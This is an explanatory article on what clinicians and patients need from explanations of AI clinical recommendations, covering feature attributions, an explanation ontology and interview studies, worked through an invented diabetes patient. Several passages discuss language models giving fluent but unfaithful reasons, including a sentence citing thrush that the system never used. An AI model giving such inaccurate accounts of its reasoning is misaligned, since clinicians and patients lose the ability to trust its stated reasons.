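# What clinicians and patients need from explanations of AI-supported clinical recommendations

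## What is an explanation of a clinical recommendation?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or patient information or a recommendation about a particular patient's care. Examples include a warning that two of a patient's medicines interact harmfully, a score for the chance of a heart attack, and a chatbot's suggestion for the next drug in a diabetes regimen. A medical textbook is not decision support, because it contains nothing about the particular patient. Explanations matter because a person usually still makes the decision and has to judge, often within a few minutes, whether to follow the advice.

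The software comes in three main kinds. The oldest applies guideline rules, which experts write as if-then statements of medical knowledge. A program checks these rules against the patient record (everything the system holds about the patient, including history, diagnoses, test results, medicines and notes). *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems* (Darlington, 2008) gives two British examples: Prodigy, which advised general practitioners on prescribing during the consultation, and the system behind NHS Direct, a telephone health line for the public.

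Statistical risk models use weights chosen to best predict an outcome, such as death within a month, from the records of many past patients. The model may be a score that a doctor can add up on paper or a neural network with too many weights for anyone to read. Either way, its output is a probability, and someone still has to decide what to do with it, such as treating patients above 20%. Decision support is the most common class of machine-learning system with regulatory approval in healthcare, according to *The need for the human-centred explanation for ML-based clinical decision support systems* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2023). Regulators often regard it as low-risk because a clinician makes the final decision, but that reasoning depends heavily on the clinician's ability to spot a bad recommendation.

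Language models are the newest kind. They can take in free-text notes as well as numbers, and they generate both a recommendation and the reasons for it in reply to a question. Whether those reasons reflect how the model reached its output (their faithfulness) has to be tested separately, because fluent writing is no guide to it. The recommendation can also be wrong. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial chatbot built on GPT-3, a model from 2020, that failed to recognise calf pain and breathing difficulty as signs of a clot in the lung. Today's models are far more capable, but they still write just as fluently when they are wrong.

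### An invented patient

A hypothetical 58-year-old patient with type 2 diabetes and heart failure takes metformin, a common first drug for diabetes. The patient's HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past two or three months, is 8.4%, above the usual target of about 7%. The system recommends adding an SGLT2 inhibitor, which makes the kidneys pass glucose into the urine, rather than a sulfonylurea, an older type of drug that makes the pancreas release more insulin.

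Current American guidance supports that choice. Novo Nordisk's *ADA* (2026), a drug maker's slide set, reproduces the treatment chart from the 2026 edition of the American Diabetes Association's *Standards of Care in Diabetes*. For patients with heart failure, the chart recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor with proven heart-failure benefit, whatever their HbA1c and whether or not they take metformin. Sulfonylureas appear only in a list of drugs for lowering glucose. Bennett reads the Standards the same way in *Pharmacologic Approaches to Glycemic Treatment*, a newsletter for the Montana health department.

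*Transforming treatment for patients with type 2 diabetes* (2026), a monograph from Alosa Health, a non-profit that takes no drug-company money, summarises the trial evidence. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 34,322 patients, those on an SGLT2 inhibitor were 23% less likely than those on placebo to die of cardiovascular causes or enter hospital with heart failure (hazard ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.84). In EMPEROR-Reduced, a trial of 3,730 people whose hearts pumped weakly, patients benefited with or without diabetes, so lower glucose can't be the whole reason for the benefit. The monograph lists no heart-failure data for sulfonylureas, but it does list weight gain and hypoglycaemia, a dangerous fall in blood glucose, as side effects.

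Someone who looked only at HbA1c might well choose the sulfonylurea. Alosa Health puts the expected fall at 1 to 1.5 points for a sulfonylurea and 0.5 to 1 for an SGLT2 inhibitor. From 8.4%, that would bring this patient to between 6.9% and 7.4% on the sulfonylurea, and to between 7.4% and 7.9% on the SGLT2 inhibitor that the system recommends. The real gap is probably smaller, because researchers tested the older drugs in patients who started with higher HbA1c, where any drug achieves more. The Standards' chart also puts both classes in the same "high" band for glucose lowering. Still, the recommendation makes sense only to a reader who knows that the aim has shifted from lowering glucose to protecting the heart.

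A sulfonylurea may not be the strongest alternative. Diabetes on the Net's *Factsheet ADA standards 2026* notes that the 2026 Standards also recommend certain GLP-1 drugs, which mimic a gut hormone, for people with type 2 diabetes, obesity and the form of heart failure in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood. The invented record doesn't include the patient's weight or the share of blood the heart pumps out, and a real system would need both to rule that option in or out.

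### Four things that go by the name "explanation"

When a clinician asks an AI system to explain itself, the request is ambiguous. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues cite a 2020 review of 85 papers that had tried to define explainability, which found no agreement on what an explanation is. Some schemes distinguish as many as nine types, but four meanings matter most for a clinical recommendation.

One kind of explanation covers how the model works in general, including what data its makers trained it on, which inputs it takes and how it combines them. Computer scientists call this a global explanation, and it is the same for every patient. A local explanation covers why the model gave its output for one patient. For the invented patient, it might list the facts that raised or lowered a risk estimate.

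A justification of the action concerns medicine and the patient, and has little to do with the software. For example, it might be that the patient has heart failure, that SGLT2 inhibitors reduce hospital admissions in people with heart failure, and that nothing in the record rules one out. All of that could be true even if the program had picked the drug at random. A proper justification also has to include the drug's possible harms. In the trial of empagliflozin, an SGLT2 inhibitor, that Alosa Health describes, 6.5% of patients on the lower dose had genital infections, compared with 1.8% on placebo. Avogaro, Gori and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing sodium–glucose co-transporter 2 inhibitors in cardiovascular–kidney–metabolic syndrome*, warn of fluid loss and low blood pressure on standing, particularly in people who also take diuretics, as many heart-failure patients do.

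A clinical recommendation can be justified without a complete account of the mechanism behind it. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues point out that doctors routinely used general anaesthesia for many years without knowing exactly how it causes unconsciousness. They knew enough about its risks and benefits to use it.

Clinicians also need to know how far to trust the system, which depends on where it works and where it fails. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues mention an algorithm that distinguished melanoma from harmless moles very well as long as the photographs were good. A doctor who knows that can disregard the result from a blurred photograph, and wouldn't gain anything more from the mathematics. They also mention a tool that judges ovarian cysts from images alone, without considering age, menopausal status or family history.

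These four can differ sharply. The standard example is a model that Caruana and colleagues described, which predicted death from pneumonia. It estimated a lower risk of dying for patients with asthma. "Asthma lowered the estimate" was an accurate local explanation. But the model had learned this pattern from training data in which hospitals had sent such patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their risk. Anyone who used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

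Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues conclude that medicine should ask less about how a model works and more about what its output means for the clinical decision. That's mostly right for the clinician at the bedside. But the pneumonia case also shows that someone, even if it isn't the clinician, has to examine how the model works, because researchers noticed the problem only when a readable, rule-based model trained on the same data produced the asthma rule.

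### What a feature attribution explains

Much of the software called "explainable AI" offers local explanations, most often feature attributions, which divide a model's output among its inputs to show how much each contributed. The best-known method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players.

Say a risk model puts the invented patient's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next year at 18%, while the average across the model's reference patients is 10%. SHAP has to account for the 8 points in between. It does so by asking what the model would estimate if it had only some of the facts, with the missing ones filled in from the reference patients. With three facts there are eight combinations (all the numbers are invented):

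| Facts available to the model | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Heart failure | 14% |
| HbA1c of 8.4% | 11% |
| Age 58 | 11% |
| Heart failure and HbA1c | 17% |
| Heart failure and age | 15% |
| HbA1c and age | 12% |
| All three | 18% |

Heart failure adds 4 points if it comes before HbA1c (10 to 14, or 11 to 15 with age already included) and 6 points if it comes after (11 to 17, or 12 to 18 with age). It comes before HbA1c in three of the six possible orders, so its average contribution is 5 points. HbA1c adds 1 point before heart failure and 3 after, for an average of 2. Age adds 1 point in every order. If v(S) is the estimate from the set of facts S, the share of fact i is the average of v(S with i) − v(S) over all orders, where S holds the facts that came before i. The shares always sum to the gap between the starting and final estimates, here 5 + 2 + 1 = 18 − 10.

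These shares are easy to over-interpret. The 2 points for HbA1c are an average over the orders in which the facts can be added, whereas removing HbA1c from the full set of facts lowers the estimate by 3 points, from 18% to 15%. The shares also depend on the reference group. If the reference patients all came from a heart-failure clinic, heart failure would get a share of zero because it would no longer set this patient apart, but the estimate would still be 18%.

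None of this justifies the drug, because the model estimates the risk of admission and does not compare an SGLT2 inhibitor with a sulfonylurea. The same three contributions would appear on the screen if the system had recommended the sulfonylurea, or nothing. They are easy to mistake for a justification because heart failure comes first in the attribution and is also the reason for the drug. The attribution reflects the fact that people with heart failure enter hospital more often, but only the trials show that this drug reduces their admissions. Age also contributes to the risk, although clinicians cannot prescribe anything for it.

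LIME, the other common method, has the same limit. Jia and colleagues describe it as a local surrogate, meaning that it fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to mimic the complex model around one prediction. The user then reads the simple model's weights.

### Two senses of "patient-centred"

"Patient-centred" can mean that an explanation is about a particular patient or that it is written for patients to read. A note to a cardiologist that cites the patient's kidney function and diuretic dose is patient-centred in the first sense, even if the patient never sees it. A leaflet explaining that SGLT2 inhibitors protect the heart in many people with diabetes is patient-centred only in the second sense. A fully patient-centred explanation draws on one patient's record, circumstances and aims, whether its reader is the clinician or the patient.

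By the 1990s, designers were working with both clinicians and patients in mind. Darlington describes OPADE, a European prescribing system that served both the doctors and nurses who used it and the patients who received its printed report. It kept a "user model" of each reader's characteristics. HealthDoc, from the same period, tailored health leaflets to each person's medical and personal details.

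For the invented patient, the clinician's version might name heart failure as the deciding fact, give the size of the trial effect and suggest reviewing the diuretic. The patient's version would use the same evidence to say that the tablet lowers their chance of going into hospital because of their heart, that it makes genital infections more likely, and that they should ask about pausing it if they are ill and can't eat. Pausing matters because, according to Avogaro and colleagues, acute illness and eating less can trigger ketoacidosis, an uncommon but serious build-up of acid in the blood.

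### From MYCIN to SHAP

Histories of explanation in medical software usually start with MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise on antibiotics for serious infections. MYCIN worked through if-then rules and asked the doctor for facts along the way. A doctor could type WHY to see the rule that had prompted a question, or HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that this feature grew out of a debugging command that Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's main author, had added to display the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then saw that the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a physician. Because MYCIN ran on the rules it displayed, its explanations accurately recorded what it had done, but they often gave only thin reasons for it. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) noted that the rule for giving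 carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside left out the reason for combining them, which is that the two antibiotics reinforce each other against a dangerous infection. They also noted that MYCIN's explanations took no account of who was asking or for what purpose. William Clancey, who tried to teach students with MYCIN's rules, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that the rules could be justified only by the deeper models of disease they rested on, which MYCIN did not contain.

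Neural networks have no rules, so they cannot provide even a trace of the rules used. LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) are post hoc methods that probe a finished model from outside. They work with almost any model, which helps to explain their spread, but critics complained that they suited the people who build models. Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* had already listed four uses for an explanation: finding errors while building the system, assuring users that the reasoning is logical, persuading them to accept unexpected advice, and teaching them. Attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP are good for the first of these. A developer who finds that a model relies heavily on the ward's telephone extension has found a bug. Jia and colleagues argue that many current explanations reflect what machine-learning researchers think a good explanation is and fit badly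 with how experts decide. Studies they cite found that radiologists rely on two to six cues and pathologists on one to four, that irrelevant information makes expert decisions worse, and that experts think in clusters of related findings. A ranked list of forty laboratory values presents far more cues than that and does not group them. Their argument comes from the psychology of expertise, though, and not from asking clinicians what they wanted to know about a particular recommendation.

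## What knowledge must an explanation bring together?

The case for giving the invented patient an SGLT2 inhibitor relied on the heart failure in the patient's record, trials in other people, and a guess about what the doctor would otherwise have prescribed. A feature attribution can identify the heart failure as a factor, but the trial evidence and information about the doctor's prescribing habits have to come from other sources.

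*Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) is an attempt by researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM to set down everything that such an explanation draws on, in a form that software can use. In computing, an ontology is a list of kinds of things and the relations between them, written formally enough for a program to draw conclusions from it. People who design AI systems can use this one to look up which kind of explanation suits a user's question and what the software needs in order to produce it.

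In the model, an explanation is based on a system recommendation and three kinds of knowledge. Domain knowledge is general medical knowledge, such as guidelines, trial results and disease mechanisms, and it is the same for every patient. Situational knowledge concerns the user and the moment of use, including the user's role, task, time and local options, so it differs between a cardiologist and a general practitioner (GP) who open the same file. The third kind is knowledge about the record of the "central object", the person or thing the recommendation is about, which in clinical decision support is the patient. The ontology also links each explanation to the question it answers, the user who asked, and the reasoning task behind the recommendation, such as ranking several drugs.

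The ontology file for *Explanation Ontology* (Das, Gruen and colleagues, 2022) defines an object record as a collection of fields that someone has gathered about an object and fed to a program. A patient's record in this sense can leave out much of what is true of the patient.

### Nine types of explanation

The same group had already searched computer science, philosophy and the social sciences for kinds of explanation. Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* that the explanations people got had depended more on what AI systems could do than on what users needed. They settled on nine types, each with a question a clinician might ask. The ontology adds a condition for each type, in effect listing what the system must have available.

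| Type | Question it answers | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Case-based | In what other cases has this recommendation applied? | At least one similar earlier case that had an explanation |
| Contextual | What about the wider situation prompted this recommendation? | Relevant facts beyond the explicit inputs |
| Contrastive | Why this drug and not the one I usually prescribe? | Two comparable recommendations, with the facts behind each |
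| Counterfactual | Would the advice change if the patient had a high cardiovascular risk? | An altered set of inputs, and the recommendation that follows from it |
| Everyday | Why does this option make sense? | Knowledge that the user already has from life or work |
| Scientific | Which studies or biological mechanisms support this? | Research evidence that bears on the case |
| Simulation-based | What would happen if we followed the advice? | A working imitation of the situation, with similar inputs |
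| Statistical | What percentage of similar patients recovered on this treatment? | Numerical evidence about the outcome in question |
| Trace-based | What steps led to the recommendation? | A stored record of the system's steps |

A contrastive explanation compares two options for the same patient. A counterfactual explanation gives the advice that would follow if a fact about the patient were different. A simulation-based explanation projects what would happen to the same patient over time under one option.

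Counterfactuals can take a lot of work to produce because the system has to run again for every "what if" question, unless designers have worked out the likely ones in advance. In a companion poster, *Explanation Ontology in Action*, Chari and colleagues (2020) consider what a system would recommend if a patient with type 2 diabetes also had a risk factor for atherosclerotic disease, in which fatty deposits narrow the arteries. The system has to combine the new fact with the patient's other details, go back to the American Diabetes Association's guidelines and produce a second drug recommendation.

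The 2020 example of the everyday type is an explanation of why staff should wear gloves with high-risk patients. For clinicians, the type also covers "clinical pearls", small pieces of practical knowledge that doctors pick up from experience. So a system that holds only guidelines and trials will lack some domain knowledge.

The trace-based type is stricter than the table suggests. The formal condition in the Explanation Ontology's *Catalog of Explanation Types* requires the steps to come from a decision tree or a knowledge-based system, a category that would include MYCIN. A language model's written reasoning would not qualify. That seems right, because such reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

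These types of explanation can overlap. For example, the 23% lower risk in the SGLT2 inhibitor trials is a statistical explanation, and it is also a scientific one because it comes from a meta-analysis. Chari, Gruen and colleagues expected such overlaps and argued for hybrid explanations that combine several types to suit the user.

### The types added in version 2

*An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (Chari, 2024) describes a second version of the ontology, which adds six types of explanation from a survey by Zhou and colleagues. A data explanation covers the data behind a model and how those data were used in a particular decision. A rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision in terms a lay person can follow. The other four cover fairness; safety and performance; the impact of a decision on the person and on society;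 and responsibility, which includes whom to contact for a human review.

Most of these concern the software and its makers. Patient records and clinical guidelines don't show who tested a model or how, so the system also needs documents about its own development. Version 2 also includes feature attributions. It classifies the output of methods such as SHAP and LIME as a kind of system recommendation, which a fuller explanation can build on.

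The formal conditions for the new types look unfinished. For five of the six, the catalogue lists the same condition as for the everyday type, and the condition for data explanations is identical to the counterfactual one. A program that relied on these conditions couldn't tell a fairness explanation from an everyday one. The error may be in the web page rather than the ontology. The plain-language conditions do differ, and Chari advises designers who don't know the formal language to use those anyway.

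### When an explanation counts as contextual

The contextual type is the closest of the nine to a patient-centred explanation. Formally, it must rest on at least one system recommendation and at least one piece of contextual knowledge that relates to either a situation or an object record.

The "or" makes this easy to satisfy. An explanation such as "The system recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, and the patient has heart failure" can qualify without mentioning who is reading or what they can prescribe. It can also qualify without any domain knowledge to connect the disease to the drug. Relevance depends entirely on the designer, who states that the explanation "is based on" a given fact. If a designer attached the patient's age to the recommendation in this way, the software would classify the result as contextual too.

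Contextual knowledge is harder to identify. Das and colleagues define it as related to, but distinct from, the information that a system uses to produce its recommendation. Under that definition, heart failure is an ordinary input for a guideline program that checks for it, but context for a program that uses only HbA1c. The distinction is sensible, but the ontology's main worked example doesn't follow it.

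### Why drug B over drug A?

The example comes from a session in which clinicians worked through a prototype for diabetes care. The system answers the clinician's question, "Why Drug B over Drug A?", while planning a treatment. It runs a deductive task, which works out what follows from given facts. The inputs are the patient's hyperglycaemia (high blood glucose), taken from the patient record, and the guidelines' statement that drug B is the preferred drug.

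The task's conclusion that drug A is not sufficient for this patient comes from the record, and its conclusion that drug B is the one to recommend comes from the guidelines. The contrastive explanation depends on both conclusions. The example's code includes the hyperglycaemia both as contextual knowledge and as an input to the task, a combination that Das and colleagues' definition rules out.

The example also doesn't explain why high glucose rules out drug A. High glucose alone would not, but it would if the patient were already taking drug A without enough effect, or if drug A were too weak to bring her glucose down to target. Whether she takes the drug would come from her record, and its strength from domain knowledge, but the example includes neither. The label on the finished explanation gives only the guideline recommendation of drug B for this patient, so a clinician who read nothing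 else would not learn what was wrong with drug A.

The ontology calls the facts behind the actual recommendation the "fact" and the facts that would have led to the alternative the "foil". In the example, however, the foil is the fact that ruled drug A out. Following the definition would produce a better explanation. For the invented patient, the facts in favour of a sulfonylurea are her HbA1c of 8.4% and the drug's somewhat larger expected effect on it. A doctor who is thinking about those facts needs an explanation that includes them and shows why heart failure outweighs them.

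### The clinician's explanation, sentence by sentence

A full explanation for the invented patient needs a few more details. She is a woman, and her GP usually adds a sulfonylurea when metformin isn't enough. Her record lists the diuretic furosemide and an eGFR of 62, a slightly low estimate of how fast her kidneys filter blood. A nurse at the practice does follow-up checks. The GP asks why the system didn't suggest a sulfonylurea.

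| What the GP reads | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Add an SGLT2 inhibitor to metformin. | System recommendation |
| You usually add a sulfonylurea at this point. | Situation |
| It might lower HbA1c a little more. | Domain knowledge |
| This patient has heart failure, and her HbA1c is 8.4%. | Patient record |
| For people with type 2 diabetes and heart failure, the American Diabetes Association recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor whatever the HbA1c. | Domain knowledge |
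| In trials, patients on these drugs were 23% less likely than those on placebo to die of cardiovascular causes or enter hospital with heart failure. | Domain knowledge |
| Her eGFR is 62, and she takes furosemide. | Patient record |
| At that eGFR the drug should lower her glucose as well, but together with a diuretic it can cause fluid loss and low blood pressure. | Domain knowledge |
| Your practice nurse can check her blood pressure and kidney function in two weeks. | Situation |

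The system would be right to recommend the SGLT2 inhibitor even without the two situational sentences. But then the sulfonylurea, which the GP asked about, would not appear on the screen. The comparison depends on the situation, because another doctor might have asked about a different drug.

Domain knowledge also determines which parts of the record are worth showing. The review *Current treatment for diabetes* reports that SGLT2 inhibitors have a minimal effect on glucose once eGFR falls below 45. So the explanation should include her eGFR of 62 but leave out most of her other test results.

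Suppose the GP asks what would change if the patient's eGFR were 35. The drug would stay the same. *Molecular pathways and emerging therapeutic targets*, a review of diabetic kidney disease, reports that the American Diabetes Association and KDIGO, the international kidney guideline body, both recommend SGLT2 inhibitors for most people with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease whose eGFR is at least 20, regardless of glucose control. But the explanation would have to change, because the drug would now protect her heart and kidneys while doing little to lower her HbA1c of 8.4%. She would probably need a second drug for that. KDIGO prefers a GLP-1 drug, according to *Caring for Australians and New Zealanders with kidney Impairment guidelines commentary*, which adds that the choice should take account of the patient's other illnesses and preferences, and of cost and availability. A counterfactual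 display that showed only whether the recommendation had changed would leave out the drug's weaker effect on glucose and the probable need for a second drug.

### A fact that the record lacks

Now the patient mentions that she has had thrush, a genital yeast infection, four times in the past year. She bought the treatment at a pharmacy each time, so her record contains nothing about it. *Current treatment for diabetes* advises thinking carefully before prescribing an SGLT2 inhibitor to people prone to these infections. In the empagliflozin trial, these infections were more than three times as common on the lower dose as on placebo. Her own risk is probably higher than the average for the trial's patients, but the trial figures can't show by how much.

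The evidence on heart failure is the same as before, so the SGLT2 inhibitor may still be the best choice. The explanation needs new sentences, though:

- She reports four episodes of thrush in the past year, which are not in her record. (From the patient, today.)
- This drug makes genital infections more likely, and good genital hygiene can reduce the risk. (Domain knowledge.)
- If infections make her want to stop the drug, she should talk to the practice first, because stopping would also end its protection for her heart. (Domain knowledge, applied to her record.)

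The relevant comparison has also changed. A sulfonylurea was the alternative only because the GP usually prescribes one. The GP now needs to know whether another drug could help the patient's heart without putting glucose in her urine. A GLP-1 drug is one possibility, but whether the 2026 Standards recommend it for her depends on her weight and the share of blood her heart pumps out with each beat, and her record has neither. The GP could have decided without those two facts before the patient mentioned her infections, but now they could change the decision.

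If the GP adds the infections to the record and runs the system again, they become an input to the new recommendation. Alternatively, a language model might write a sentence about them underneath the old recommendation. The two results could look the same to the GP. The second version would meet the ontology's condition for a contextual explanation even though the infections had played no part in the recommendation.

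### Testing the model

Chari and colleagues drew the ontology's requirements from the literature and from sessions with diabetes specialists. They then tested it with competency questions, questions that a knowledge base should be able to answer if it covers its subject. The 2020 paper has five, all from a system designer's viewpoint. One was which AI methods can generate a trace-based explanation, and the answer was knowledge-based systems and decision trees. Another was which explanation suits a system that has ranked several medications, and the answer was a contrastive one.

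This is a fair test of a reference tool for designers, although the same people wrote the questions and the ontology. It does not show that the explanations are useful in care, because no clinician or patient used them to make a decision in the test. The ontology supplies slots for the content of an explanation, and someone still has to build the software that fills them with accurate sentences. Chari's thesis applies version 2 to six cases, including drug recommendation, meal choice and credit approval, but these cases also show only what the ontology can represent.

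The "central object" is a more serious difficulty. The term is general because the ontology also has to cover loan applicants. In the model, a user has a question, a situation and personal characteristics such as education, while the central object has only a record. When the GP is the user, the patient is therefore present only as data, and the model doesn't prompt a designer to find out what the patient already knows or wants from treatment. A designer could store the patient's preferences as fields in the record, or treat the patient as the user of a separate version. Neither quite suits a consultation in which the GP and patient decide together but only the GP is looking at the screen.

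#### The patient as someone who reasons

In *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition*, Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026) present a Clinical World Model that describes care as an interaction among the patient, the provider and an "ecosystem" of records, devices, services and software. In this model, the patient's decision process has the same structure as the clinician's. Both take in information, form hypotheses and plans through quick intuition and slower analysis, check them, and act.

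The clinician and the patient bring different inputs to the process. The patient hears about the diagnosis and options from someone else, so trust and clear communication affect what she takes in. She also draws on other patients, her community and the internet. Her "lifeworld" (bodily experience, emotions, goals and values) and her circumstances (such as support, money and other constraints) have no equivalent among the clinician's inputs. She relies on health literacy rather than the clinician's formal medical knowledge.

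In this framework, the clinician learns only what the patient chooses to disclose about her circumstances. The patient with thrush, for example, had known about it for a year, and the GP learned of it only because she brought it up. Safavi-Naini and colleagues also point out that patients live with an illness continuously while clinicians see it at intervals, which is another reason records have gaps.

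They also treat a clinician's bias as something to minimise, but a patient's values as a proper input to the decision. If the patient would accept a somewhat higher risk of hospital admission to avoid constant infections, that is a reason to choose a different drug. An explanation containing only the trial results would have left it out.

One weakness of the framework, which the paper acknowledges, is that nobody has yet validated it on real clinical systems. Another is that it takes the autonomous patient of Western medical ethics as its reference case, and where a family makes the decision, it applies the patient model to the family as a whole. It also treats role, setting and task as separate dimensions, with 86 provider roles, 12 settings and 58 tasks, which together with other dimensions produce billions of combinations. The paper concludes that success in one combination is only minimal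 evidence about another, which seems too strong as a general rule. An explanation that GPs find clear will probably be clear to many nurse prescribers too, and how far such evidence carries over needs to be measured.

The ontology is more practical for system builders because it lists the parts of an explanation, while the Clinical World Model mainly describes the people who would receive one. The two could be used together. The ontology already has classes for a person's question, situation and characteristics. A designer could attach these to the patient as well as the clinician, and mark which facts came from the patient's own account.

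#### Explanations that make sense and explanations that are accurate

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, organise explanations by purpose instead of by type. They separate explainable AI, which covers how a model reached its output, from what they call Explanatory AI, which covers why a recommendation makes sense to the person who has to act on it. Their account, like the ontology, calls for domain knowledge and attention to the user's situation, but it treats the situation in more detail. One of their ten design principles is a switch between help with an immediate task and teaching for a quieter moment. This partly reflects what they heard from home-care nurses, who said, among other things, that they wanted only the bottom line when busy but would accept more detail on quiet evening shifts.

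They also set out five separate standards for an explanation. It should be plausible to the user, faithful to the source it claims to represent, factually true, valid by professional standards, and useful for the decision. The ontology's conditions specify what goes into an explanation but leave its quality to the designer.

The sentence about thrush shows why the standards have to be separate. If a language model adds it to an old recommendation, the sentence can be plausible, true, medically sound and useful. But it is unfaithful if it says that the system chose the drug after considering her infections. Meske and colleagues would let an explanation leave out minor factors, but never give a reason that its source doesn't support. Applying that rule would reveal the error if the software records which facts the system used to make the recommendation.

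Their evidence about users is thin. They interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care, assigned by the institution's managers, and interviewed six AI experts from their own professional network. None of the nursing staff said they wanted to know how the algorithm worked. The example screens that accompany the design principles have not been tested with users. Home-care work also differs from prescribing, and a GP choosing between two classes of drug may want to know things that a nurse documenting a wound does not.

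## What do clinicians want explained?

Most of the evidence comes from interviews and from sessions where researchers watch clinicians try out a mock-up. These studies usually involve 10 to 25 volunteers. They record what clinicians say would help, which may differ from what improves their decisions. Still, clinicians in different countries and specialties ask similar questions, and they ask more about the patient and the decision than about the software.

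### Early findings

Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance*, gave primary-care clinicians a prototype for diagnosing balance disorders. The paper lists eight participants but gives results for seven. Each clinician entered the facts about up to eight invented patients and received a diagnosis, its certainty as a percentage, and a list of the facts behind it. The researchers had written every diagnosis in advance and made half of them wrong.

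Four participants had trouble with the certainty percentage. One asked whether 19% meant a 19% chance that the diagnosis was correct. Another was puzzled that the diagnoses that seemed right had the lowest percentages. That participant's confusion was reasonable, because the researchers had made up the percentages too, and diagnoses with high certainty were wrong exactly as often as those with low certainty.

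Participants also wanted a description of a typical case, to check whether the patient fitted the disease. They asked for the evidence against a diagnosis as well as the evidence for it, and for the mechanism that linked a test result to the disease. Without that, one said, the list of facts "just tells me what I know already". For about a quarter of the suggestions, participants wanted a differential diagnosis, meaning the competing diagnoses a doctor tries to rule out. The longer of two lists of facts also seemed to make people accept more wrong diagnoses, and larger experiments have since tested this effect.

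Four years later, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2019) interviewed 10 clinicians from Canadian intensive care units and emergency departments. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) reports that these clinicians valued feature importance scores because they drew attention to the patient's own characteristics. They also wanted a certainty score for each prediction, since a model's overall accuracy wasn't enough. They doubted explanations that present similar past patients, because these explanations depend on how the system defines "similar", and patients who look alike can have very different outcomes.

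In *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research published up to July 2024. They screened 11,888 records and kept 22 studies, 16 of them about explanation. In 11 of the 16, participants wanted to know which features of the case had led to the output and how much each had mattered. The next most common requests were for the certainty of the output and for similar cases. Global explanations, which cover the model as a whole, came up in six studies.

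This ranking is not very reliable. The review was meant to cover health professionals and exclude developers, but one of its studies, by Hong and colleagues, interviewed people who build models in several industries, including software and social media. The review repeatedly quotes that study on what clinicians want. Model builders want a list of influential features mainly to find faults, while a doctor with a patient waiting would want one for other reasons. Counting studies also shows only how often a topic came up, and researchers often raise feature importance themselves because it is the method available to them.

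### Does this fit my patient?

A clinician may want to know whether the patient resembles the people whose records trained the model. For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), Mingels interviewed eight clinicians at Dutch academic or specialist hospitals and eight AI experts in 2024. Mingels had invited 26 clinicians, so the eight who agreed were probably keener on AI than most. Each participant looked at documents that describe AI models in three standard formats: Model Cards, which developers write mainly for one another; Model Facts sheets, which borrow the idea of the fact box on a medicine; and the TRIPOD-AI checklist, which is for academic papers on prediction models.

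Clinicians wanted to know where the training patients came from, how many there were, whom the developers had excluded and how the patients divided into groups. One asked whether a model trained only on patients with N1 cancer would suit a patient with N2, where the cancer has spread further into the lymph nodes. As an example of what can go wrong, Mingels describes INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have finished curative treatment. It gave inadequate recommendations when researchers in another study used it to guide the choice of first treatment.

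Clinicians may also want to know whether the facts of the case are consistent with one another. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied treatment for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. They followed six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds, then asked 25 fellows (qualified doctors in specialist training) to think aloud as they worked through four real cases. Each doctor had an AI display for three of the cases and none for the fourth. The displays drew on the 100 past patients whose condition was most similar.

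One display listed the features that a patient shared with these similar patients and those that set the patient apart. The distinguishing features influenced doctors, but the researchers saw no sign that the shared ones did. For a woman in her sixties, the display flagged a history of heart-valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluids. Her latest heart scan showed no valve disease. Four of the five doctors who saw the flag looked for more evidence, decided that the valve disease had resolved, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors who worked on her case without AI gave her more than a litre. The study did not measure whether giving more fluid was better for her.

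This limits the usefulness of feature attributions, because the facts they rank highest are often the ones the doctor noticed first. A GP who has treated the hypothetical patient's heart failure for years would learn nothing from seeing it at the top of a list.

### What did the system not see?

Clinicians know that records leave out much of what matters about a patient. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed 10 physicians about an imaginary hospital system that recommends drug doses. The physicians expected it to miss what they learn from examining and talking to patients, as well as social and psychological problems. They also knew that records contain mistakes, which the system would treat as correct. Some of the 11 Dutch clinicians in the study by Röber and colleagues worried about patients' wishes and beliefs,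 which one of them called "soft features".

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports similar views from interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses working in intensive care in Australia. The interviews were about a tool that gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient may deteriorate. Nine of the 14 wanted information beyond vital signs, such as the patient's history and other illnesses. In children's units, this could include the parents' concerns.

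Giving the system more data helps only with facts that someone has recorded. When a fact hasn't been recorded, the display can at least list it as missing. A note that the invented patient's weight isn't on file would prompt the GP to check it before choosing a drug, which is much more useful than a general warning that the system may lack relevant information.

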